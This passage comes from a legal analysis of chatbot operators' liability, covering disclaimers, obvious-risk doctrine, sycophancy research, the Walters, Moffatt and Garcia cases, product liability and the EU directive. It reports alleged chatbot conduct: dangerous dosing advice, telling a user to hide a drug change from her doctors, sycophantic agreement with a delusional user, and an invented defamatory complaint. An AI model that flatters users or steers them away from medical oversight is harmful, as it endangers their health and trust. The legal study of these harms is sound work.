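Lord Hoffmann made exceptions for people who have no genuine and informed choice and for people who lack capacity, such as children who cannot recognise a danger and prisoners in despair.

In *The White Lion Hotel (A Partnership) v James* (2021), the hotel argued that, under *Tomlinson*, an adult who chooses to run an obvious risk can never sue. Christopher James, a wedding guest, had sat on the sill of his second-floor window on a hot night in 2015, probably to cool down, and fallen to his death. The sill was only 46 centimetres above the floor, and a device to stop the window opening so far would have cost £7 or £8. Lady Justice Davies held that there was no such absolute rule. The obviousness of a risk is one consideration, and sometimes a decisive one. But James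 had been using the room in a normal way, and the device would have cost very little. His widow won damages, reduced by 60 per cent for his carelessness.

*Tomlinson* is still good law. In 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by a footballer who cut his hand climbing a locked gate to fetch a ball, and Gatehouse Chambers' *Obvious risks* (2026) concludes that such cases remain very difficult to win. An operator would therefore have a good defense in England against a healthy adult who asked for help with a stunt and hurt himself attempting it. Asking a chatbot about a painkiller is closer to opening a hotel window, because it is an ordinary use of the service and checking a dose takes little effort.

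### Whether a wrong answer is obvious

Operators can fairly say that most adults know chatbots make mistakes. However, the man in the medicine case needed to know that one particular sentence was wrong. A wrong dose reads as fluently as a right one, and he asked because he did not know the answer.

Suppose a car park has a sign warning that some of its paving slabs may give way, but all the slabs look alike. The sign is true, but a visitor cannot use it to decide where to step. He can avoid the danger only by staying out, although the owner has invited him in. The disclaimer under an AI service's text box has the same weakness. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning does not protect an occupier unless it was enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe.

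Like the user, the operator does not know which individual answers are wrong, but it knows which kinds of question are dangerous to get wrong. It could put a warning in every answer about medicine doses, telling the user to check the number against the packet, and the user could act on that. If it put warnings on every answer, people would soon learn to ignore them.

Some wrong answers are obvious. Nearly everyone would recognize the mistake if a chatbot recommended taking a hundred tablets, so the operator would have a strong defense if an adult took them and sued, unless that person had been too ill to judge the advice.

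### How people respond to wrong and flattering answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 participants without medical training rated answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on a health website and others from a language model, and physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated even the less accurate model answers about as highly as the doctors' and often said they would follow them. People may not do what they say they would in a survey, but the result is direct evidence that an ordinary reader would not discover the errors on casual inspection.

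Disclaimers work better when they are about a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. Vaguer wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

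Bo and colleagues (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a general disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people who answered questions on logic and estimation. The measures reduced excessive reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people choose when to rely on the model, because they also made people less likely to follow good advice. A general disclaimer therefore has some value, and an operator that displays one takes more care than an operator that does not, but it is a poor substitute for a warning next to the specific number that is in doubt.

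Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that medical disclaimers appeared in 26 per cent of language models' answers to health questions in 2022, but in only about 1 per cent in 2025. Fewer disclaimers may be reasonable if the answers are better, but an operator could hardly argue that including them in answers was impractical when earlier models had done so.

Flattery makes the danger harder to see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that he was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model rated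 themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25 per cent), and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

They also rated the flattering model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effect, so it was not confined to gullible people. The quarrels were minor and the study measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it does not show that flattery causes delusions or violence. But it undermines the argument that a sensible user would notice the danger, because the users most affected thought they were getting better advice.

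### Walters and Moffatt

OpenAI's warnings have helped it win one case. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced an invented complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on three independent grounds.

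The judge first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it can be inaccurate. Riehl could also check the answer against the real complaint, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters had not shown that Riehl believed the answer. The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had no damages to recover.

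The part of the ruling about fault may be more useful to operators than the part about warnings. The judge refused to hold a company liable for every falsehood merely because its model can produce them. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman approves of that reasoning but has reservations about her comparison of OpenAI with industry standards, because identifying the industry and its standards can make a suit long and expensive. The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts.

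Air Canada lost a similar argument in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, which the chatbot had linked to, did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$650. The tribunal handles small claims, and Jasper Wong points out in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* that its member cited no authority for holding that the airline owed a duty of care.

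The two results are consistent because Riehl was a journalist who had warnings and a document he could check, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares and could reasonably expect the right answer. The man in the medicine case falls between them. Unlike Riehl, he meant to act on the answer, but he was not asking a pharmacy.

### What the operator told people to expect

The effect of a disclaimer depends partly on what else a company says about its product. Wong argues that in England the scope of a chatbot provider's duty would depend heavily on the provider's own claims. He relies on two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*. In *Khan*, a doctor negligently failed to tell a woman that she carried the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism, but the doctor had to pay only for the haemophilia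 because the advice had concerned only that condition.

On this approach, a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" might have to meet the standard of a competent human secretary. Wong thinks a general disclaimer could not eliminate the duty, just as it would not for a person who gave detailed medical advice for a fee. He also doubts that courts would hold a provider to whatever its chatbot claims about itself, since users can manipulate it into claiming almost anything.

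This matters in the American suits over medical advice, although American courts would not apply the same test. When Scott Winters, the pastor who had an embolism, sued OpenAI, the company responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and is no substitute for medical care. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* contrasts this with the company's invitation to upload health records to ChatGPT Health and its statement that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but Winters cannot have relied on ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026, six months after he fell ill. Florida's suit concerns the company's claims more generally, alleging that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

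Winters has a better argument from the conversation itself. He alleges that when he described tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous", and that it told him to stay in his recliner. Quartz (2026) reports that, by his account, it told him to seek medical attention only after eight to ten more episodes. If that is right, the chatbot told him not to do what the disclaimer recommended, and its operator could hardly rely on that disclaimer.

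The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, make a similar claim. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, and no court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* adds that ChatGPT allegedly advised her to hide the change from her doctors. OpenAI could argue that any adult would recognise that advice as bad, but her parents could reply that it kept the change from the people most likely to correct the mistake.

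OpenAI's strongest argument about obvious danger is in the suit over Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose in May 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug, and suggested adding Benadryl (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Although most students know that mixing drugs is risky, few know which combinations can kill, and a user who asks for that information is trying to avoid the danger. His parents' lawyers also allege that ChatGPT encouraged riskier behaviour for months (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*), which would weaken OpenAI's claim that he chose the risk for himself.

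### Dividing the blame

Even if a warning does not defeat a claim, it may reduce the damages. Most American states use *comparative fault*, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the plaintiff's damages are reduced by his percentage. If the man's liver failure cost him $2 million and a jury put 40 per cent of the blame on him, he would recover $1.2 million in California or Florida. At 55 per cent, he would recover $900,000 in California but nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most negligence plaintiffs who are more than half to blame from recovering damages. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, any carelessness by the plaintiff that contributed to the injury generally defeats the claim.

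A jury would probably hold the packet against him more than the disclaimer, because the packet stated the maximum dose and he could have read it in a few seconds. His lawyers would reply that he had read it, that the usual dose had stopped working, and that he had asked in order to find out whether he could safely take more. Jurors could reasonably put some blame on him, but it is hard to see why they should put most of it on him when he had asked.

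*Assumption of risk* is the older defense that a plaintiff chose to face a known danger. California narrowed it in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), in which a woman hurt her hand playing touch football. People who take part in an activity such as a sport cannot sue over its inherent risks, though nobody may increase those risks. In most other situations, choosing to face a risk counts only as comparative fault. An operator could argue that errors are as inherent in chatbots as collisions are in football. But the *Knight* court worried that liability would discourage vigorous play, and correcting wrong doses would not make a chatbot worse for anyone.

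### Waivers

A disclaimer tells the user about a risk, whereas a waiver is an agreement not to sue over it. The leading case on waivers is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that Hugo Tunkl had to sign before a charitable research hospital would admit him. The court considered whether the business was suitable for public regulation, provided a service of great public importance, and offered that service to anyone who met its standards. It also considered whether the business had more bargaining power than its customers, whether it used a standard contract without an option to pay more for protection, and whether customers placed themselves under its control. A waiver can be invalid even if only some of these are true.

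A general chatbot serves nearly everyone on standard terms that nobody negotiates, but its operator would argue that people do not need a chatbot the way they need a hospital and can use a competitor's. Californian courts usually enforce waivers signed at gyms and ski resorts, so this argument is serious for a chatbot that writes poems and much weaker for a product that collects health records and answers medical questions. No Californian waiver can excuse gross negligence, and in Britain the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

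### The user with delusions

Warnings help least when people cannot judge what they read. Michigan judges have not let jurors consider a visitor's disability when deciding whether a danger was obvious. In *Kandil-Elsayed*, Justice Bernstein urged his colleagues to reconsider this because a blind visitor may be unable to see what others can. A psychotic user has a similar difficulty with a chatbot that agrees with him. He may believe the disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes and still be certain that it is right about a conspiracy.

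Lord Hoffmann's exception for people who lack capacity would help such a user in England. American law is harsher, because courts generally hold mentally ill adults to the standard of a reasonable person. But in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to reduce the damages of a hospital patient who had jumped from a window, because the hospital had undertaken to prevent her from harming herself. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the House of Lords held the police liable for failing to prevent a prisoner's suicide, even though he had chosen it, but halved the damages.

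An operator would argue that it should not be held to a hospital's standard because it never had custody of its users. That is a good argument when a user shows no signs of illness. It is less convincing after the operator's own system has flagged signs of psychosis, because the operator then has reason to think the user cannot make use of a general warning. In the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, a jury might accept that he was partly to blame and still find that a disclaimer about mistakes did not excuse the chatbot for agreeing with him for months.

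### People who never see the warning

The stranger in the banned-user case, the accounting firm in the reseller case and Suzanne Adams saw no disclaimer, so the operator can use its warnings against their claims only to show that it tried to make its users more careful.

*Walters* is only an apparent exception. Walters lost partly because of warnings to somebody else, but a false accusation harms a person's reputation only if a reader takes it seriously, so a warning that stops the reader from believing it prevents the harm. But if Soelberg believed what ChatGPT told him about his mother, it makes no difference to her estate that a sensible reader would not have believed it.

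The operator can try to shift blame to the attacker. In a 1991 California case, a jury had put 75 per cent of the blame for an assault in a bar on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim. The appeals court limited the bar's liability for pain and suffering to its own share, but the bar still owed all the medical bills and lost earnings except the victim's 5 per cent. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a careless shop could not reduce its liability by blaming a gunman. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for owners and operators of commercial or real property when someone is attacked there. If a Florida plaintiff persuaded a court to treat a chatbot service as premises, the operator might therefore be able to reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. A plaintiff who relied on ordinary negligence could still cite the 1997 rule.

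## How product liability would judge the same harm

The families suing OpenAI in the coordinated California proceeding rely on product liability as well as negligence. A business that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries the product causes even if the business was careful, so the families' lawyers can focus on ChatGPT's defects instead of OpenAI's conduct. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule, strict product liability, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the head. The judges wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the people who suffer them are powerless to protect themselves.

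### Three kinds of defect

A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. Chatbots rarely have this kind of defect because every user gets the same model, faults included. But a hosting mistake can produce one. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration on some of its servers had made its Claude models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If a mistake like that garbled a dose and injured a user, the user would not have to show that the model's design was defective, because the operator had not run the model as intended.

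A *design defect* affects every copy of a product. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits and usually consider whether a safer design was available. California plaintiffs can use either test, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the state's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Florida's Supreme Court prefers the consumer-expectation test, and in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) it refused to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design existed.

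The choice of test could decide the medicine case. The man could tell a Florida jury that ordinary people do not expect a confident answer about a painkiller to destroy their liver. The operator would reply that everybody expects some mistakes and that it had warned of them under the text box. In California, the operator would add that jurors do not know from everyday experience how often a language model gets a dose wrong, which would push the case towards the risk-utility test and expert witnesses.

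A product can also have a *warning defect* if its maker did not adequately warn of a risk it knew or could have known about. The plaintiff has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read the existing label will usually fail to show this.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

None of this applies unless the chatbot is a product, and American courts have long refused to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product, but said that software might be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do. Both points are relevant to chatbots, which are software that produces words.

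The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it.

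The company argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Earlier courts had refused to treat the ideas in *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products, but a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as one in a suit that blamed the app for distracting a driver. Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from its ideas or expressions. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

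That line is harder to draw than the ruling suggests. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but the same is true of almost any harmful conversation with a chatbot, because its design produces the words. In the underage case, the false birth date and the chatbot's habit of agreeing fall easily on the product side. The man in the medicine case was harmed by one false sentence, and although he could complain that the app had no check on doses, a judge might treat that as a complaint about the sentence itself.

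Garcia's negligence claim also survived. She argued that the company's control over its app gave it a special relationship with her son, which was the theory closest to premises law, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for it. The Florida cases on preventing suicide depend on physical custody, as in a hospital. Conway relied instead on *McCain*, the case about the trenching machine and the power cable. By releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk of harm that it was in a position to control, so it owed a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. This part of the ruling should worry operators more than the part about products, because it applies to any chatbot with known dangers, whether or not a court considers it a product.

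The ruling also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design and had supplied specialised chips and cloud services without which it "wouldn't be a product". Character.AI's use of technology similar to a model whose workings Google had made public would not have been enough. A cloud company that helps a customer build a model into an app may therefore be liable under product law for harm the app causes, while premises law puts little responsibility on a company that only rents out machines.

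Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four similar ones in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge had declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and then decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

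### The social media rulings and verdicts

Judges in the social media litigation had already disagreed about whether platforms are products. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state suits in Los Angeles, held that they are not, but let the negligence claims go forward. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits in Oakland, went through the platforms feature by feature and held that some features, such as parental controls and age verification, were enough like tangible goods to count as products. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's app was a product, but Ramakrishnan says that no state's courts have clearly settled the question for software in general.

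The first verdict in an individual user's suit came in Judge Kuhl's court, where the plaintiff had no product claim. A 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in March the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before trial. Kuhl refused to order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

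The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds, partly to avoid Section 230. A product claim would have attacked the same features. The verdict therefore suggests that being unable to bring a product claim hurts a plaintiff less than one might expect, at least when she can prove carelessness from the company's own records. Chatbot companies would find it harder than Meta to separate their design from other people's content, because their models write the content.

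The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with the state in its case about harm to children on Meta's platforms, and the penalty was $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In August, during a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections for young people (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). The judge approved the agreement on 26 August (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). In the second Los Angeles case, Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, leaving Snap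 as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

The settlements show what Meta was willing to pay to avoid further trials, but they set no precedent on whether software is a product.

### Harm without a sale

Ramakrishnan argues that even if courts call AI models products, product liability can only supplement negligence. Product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product, and a model can do great harm without anybody selling it.

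If a developer's poor security lets an insider steal a model's parameters and use the model to kill people, the victims have no product claim because the developer never distributed the model. They could sue for negligence instead. Florida's Supreme Court allowed a similar suit over the theft of anthrax from a government laboratory in *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Victims would also have no product claim if a spy intercepted a model on its way to a government office for testing, or if a developer gave an outside tester private access without checking whether criminals had infiltrated the tester's staff.

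The largest gap in product liability is internal use. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's psychotic beliefs about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. In 2026, models broke into real companies during security tests, and these cases fall into the same gap because the developers were testing the models, not selling them.

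Open-weight releases are harder to classify. A company that publishes a model to attract customers for its other services has arguably distributed it commercially, while a university that publishes one for research almost certainly has not. Courts could extend product liability to such releases, but Ramakrishnan warns of a side effect. Product liability generally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built the university's model into a free app could be strictly liable for faults he had no way to find.

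This limit, however, does not matter in most suits against operators. The consumer apps in the medicine and underage cases are commercial services that the operators offer to the public, and a free app that makes money in other ways would probably qualify too.

### Two jury instructions

Ramakrishnan's other objection does apply to ordinary consumer apps. He compares two of California's standard jury instructions. Instruction 401 is the negligence standard of the reasonably careful person. Under instruction 1204, on the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider:

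- how serious the potential harm was;
- how likely it was;
- whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product;
- what that design would have cost;
- what disadvantages it would have had.

Some complaints about chatbots fit instruction 1204 well. For example, if a system prompt told the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, jurors can consider what would have happened without that line. But an automated training process finds a model's parameters by trial and error, so developers do not design them the way engineers design a brake. When a model has a dangerous tendency that nobody intended, the real complaint may be that the company tested it too little, and asking about alternative designs addresses that only indirectly.

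Monitoring failures fit product liability less well. In the underage case, eleven flagged messages went unread. Under the negligence instruction (401), a juror can ask whether a careful company would have had somebody read them. Under the design defect instruction (1204), she has to find something wrong with the chatbot's design, although the classifier worked and the failure was in staffing. The right amount of human review also depends on the classifier's accuracy, and jurors can judge the two together in a negligence claim but must separate them in a design claim.

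Ramakrishnan also considers operators that use a separate model to watch for misuse. If that model reviews every conversation but never sends anything back to the chatbot, it may not be part of the product that users receive. The operator's liability for a missed warning could then depend on how its engineers connected the two programs.

He also worries about whose safety jurors have in mind. Product law began as protection for consumers. Courts now let injured bystanders sue, but the consumer-expectation test can still work against them. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim in 1998 because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a chatbot that helps plan an attack may do what its user expects.

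A plaintiff can usually bring both a product liability claim and a negligence claim, so the product claim need not displace the negligence claim. Ramakrishnan replies that the same jury hears both and that judges might not let jurors decide them differently. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors who found a car's design free of defects could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. That should not affect a claim about unread flags, which isn't about design, but the girl's lawyers would need to keep the two claims separate from the start.

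These objections are good reasons to keep negligence claims available, but instruction 1204 helps an injured user in California more than they imply. The operator has the test results, error rates and records of rejected designs, and under 1204 it must prove that its design was worth the risk, whereas under 401 the plaintiff must prove that the operator was careless. The man in the medicine case would much prefer to rely on 1204 if a judge let him.

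Ramakrishnan has reservations about strict liability but is open to it for flagrant behaviour, such as encouraging clearly psychotic delusions, because injured people would be more certain of compensation. He thinks the disadvantage is that a company facing claims larger than its assets would have less reason to be careful.

### Sharkey's case for the product approach

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known argument for treating AI as a product in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Her model is the regulation of medical devices. Makers of machine-learning devices keep changing them after sale, and the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to rethink a system built around approval before sale. Sharkey wants the agency to monitor devices in use more closely. Until that monitoring is working, she argues, product suits can bring out information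 about failures and give companies a reason to prevent them.

Sharkey's argument partly answers the complaint that product law looks only at a finished object, because the devices she has in mind are never finished. She also says plaintiffs can cite a developer's choices about data, training and testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan accepts this and objects only that jurors would give those choices the wrong weight.

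Sharkey's comparison is strongest for a product that collects health records and answers medical questions, because a regulator might supervise it. Most chatbots have no regulator like the FDA to learn from the suits and act on them. Information from the suits would still reach the public and other operators unless the companies settled every case first. In a forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham, Sharkey would assign some harms from AI to product liability and others to negligence, so she and Ramakrishnan disagree less than it first appears.

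### A safer design and what it cost

Plaintiffs who rely on the risk-utility test usually need an example of a safer design. The Chinese developer Moonshot provided one for hacking risks in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

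Suppose the accounting firm in the reseller case sued over a different model, whose developer had left such material in. Moonshot's removal of it is good evidence that this was feasible, at least for models trained later. Ordinary users seem to lose little, since Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi led the open-weight models on one independent index in December. Security staff who test their own networks would lose some help.

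The benefit is also modest. The model kept about nine tenths of its hacking ability and remained far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the firm would struggle to prove that the change would have kept an intruder out. The developer could fairly argue that a classifier on a hosted service would stop more attacks and leave the skill available to people with a good reason to use it. That argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the classifier, but gaps in its training remain unless someone retrains it.

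### Strict liability along the chain

In negligence, each company is liable for its own carelessness. Under strict product liability, the injured person can sue any commercial seller in the chain of distribution, including a shop that never opened the box. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), a California appeals court applied this rule to Amazon after a hoverboard from an independent seller on its website caught fire. The court considered whether Amazon could press for safer goods, whether it might be the only company the plaintiff could reach, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation.

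By that reasoning, a reseller of API access looks like a seller, and so does a company that hosts an open-weight model. If the developer is in China and hard to sue, the American host may be the only company an injured person can practically sue. Under premises law, a host that had chosen a reputable model and tested it well would probably have a good defense, at least outside states with stricter rules. That care would not be a defense under strict liability, and the host might be unable to recover the damages from anyone else, because open-weight licences commonly disclaim all warranties.

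Companies that use a product to provide a service have a stronger defense against strict liability. In *Silverhart v. Mount Zion Hospital* (1971), a California court held that a hospital was not strictly liable for a surgical needle that broke during an operation, because it used needles and did not sell them. A hospital that gave its patients a chatbot could make the same argument. If it succeeded, the operator and the developer would be left to answer for the model's defects.

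### The European directive

EU legislation has settled much of what American judges dispute. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied without a commercial purpose. The directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs and it is unclear whether the Act covers software.

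A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. This standard resembles the consumer-expectation test, but it is based on what the public may reasonably demand, so the expectations of the person who misused the product do not limit a bystander's claim. The factors courts must consider include a product's ability to keep learning after release.

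The directive also addresses several of the difficulties Ramakrishnan raises. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defense if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. A plaintiff facing an unexplained answer from a language model is an obvious candidate for this second presumption.

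In the medicine case, the operator would argue that bad advice does not make its system a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's introductory text still says that information is not a product. The man's lawyers would reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake, whereas the AI system is itself a product and made the mistake. Their argument seems better, because legislators deliberately named AI systems, and few chatbots do anything except produce information.

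Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The accounting firm, as a business, could not claim. An operator cannot exclude liability in its terms of service. It can argue for lower damages because the user was careless, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm.

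### The AI LEAD Act and a Californian rule

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. It would settle throughout the United States whether AI systems count as products, and it would treat a host as a developer if the host substantially modified someone else's model. The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

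California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has prevented a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute carelessness, defect and causation.

### The regimes compared

The table sets out the usual American rules, which vary by state, beside the European directive.

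| | Negligence | Premises liability | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | Anyone foreseeably injured, with limits on failures to protect strangers and on purely financial loss | Mainly visitors; outsiders if the danger leaves the property | Users and bystanders with an injury or damaged property | Individuals, including bystanders, but not companies |
| **What they must prove** | Duty, carelessness, causation and damage | The same, plus control of the place and usually notice of the danger | A product, a defect, causation and damage | A defect, causation and damage, with presumptions to help |
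| **Who answers** | Each careless company | Each company in control | Every commercial seller in the chain | The manufacturer; importers and some distributors if it is outside the EU |
| **Defences left** | Reasonable care; the plaintiff's own fault | The same, plus obvious danger in some states | No defect; unforeseeable misuse; the plaintiff's own fault | No defect; a defect nobody could have discovered, in most states; the claimant's own fault |
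| **Medicine case** | Strong | Possible, but adds little | Uncertain, because the complaint is about words | Fairly strong, if the answer counts as a failure of the system |
| **Underage case** | Strong on both the conversation and the unread flags | Useful for the sign-up page and the unread flags | Strong on age checks and agreeableness, weak on the flags | Similar to US product liability, with help on proof |
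| **Banned-user case** | Weak unless the model helped him | Weak, because the attack happened elsewhere | Weak unless the model helped him | Weak unless the model helped him |
| **Reseller case** | Weak, because the loss is financial | Weak for the same reason | Weak for the same reason, though the reseller would be within reach | No claim, because the victim is a business |

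## Section 230 and the First Amendment as barriers

American operators have two federal defences against negligence, premises and product claims. If either succeeds, the judge can end the case without deciding whether the operator took reasonable care. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from claims over information that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits private lawsuits over speech as well as criminal laws, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to penalise it.

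### What Section 230 protects

The main clause of Section 230 protects a company that runs an online service from lawsuits that treat it as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The clause therefore does not protect a company from liability for harmful words it helped to create.

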